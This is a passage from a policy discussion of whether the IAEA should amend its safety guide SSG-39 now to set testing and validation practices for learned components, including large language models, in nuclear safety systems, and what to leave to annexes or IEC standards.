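But waiting also has drawbacks. Some of the missing experience will never come, because the most important accidents are too rare. Meanwhile, regulators will have to decide on applications, and each will develop its own practice and then defend it in the committees. Johnson and Duchac point out that member states would not endorse an IAEA standard that conflicted unnecessarily with their national requirements. Hardly any country seems to have a binding nuclear rule on learned components yet, so a common standard would conflict with few national requirements now, but each new national rule will make conflict harder to avoid.

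The IAEA could reasonably start amending SSG-39 now to recommend that developers freeze a component before testing it, keep the test data separate, state where the component may be used and agree on the pass mark in advance. This advice would have been right for the neural networks of 2021 and is right for large language models, and it does not depend on years of service in nuclear plants. The case for moving early is weaker for other recommendations.

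The acceptable error rate and the share of evidence that may come from a simulator do depend on experience, and they resemble the subjects on which the committee split in 2012. It would be safer to leave them to an annex, a technical document or the IEC's standards, which the responsible bodies can revise without reopening the guide's recommendations. But an applicant could then follow the amended SSG-39 completely and still not know whether 5,200 simulator runs with a few errors would satisfy the regulator.
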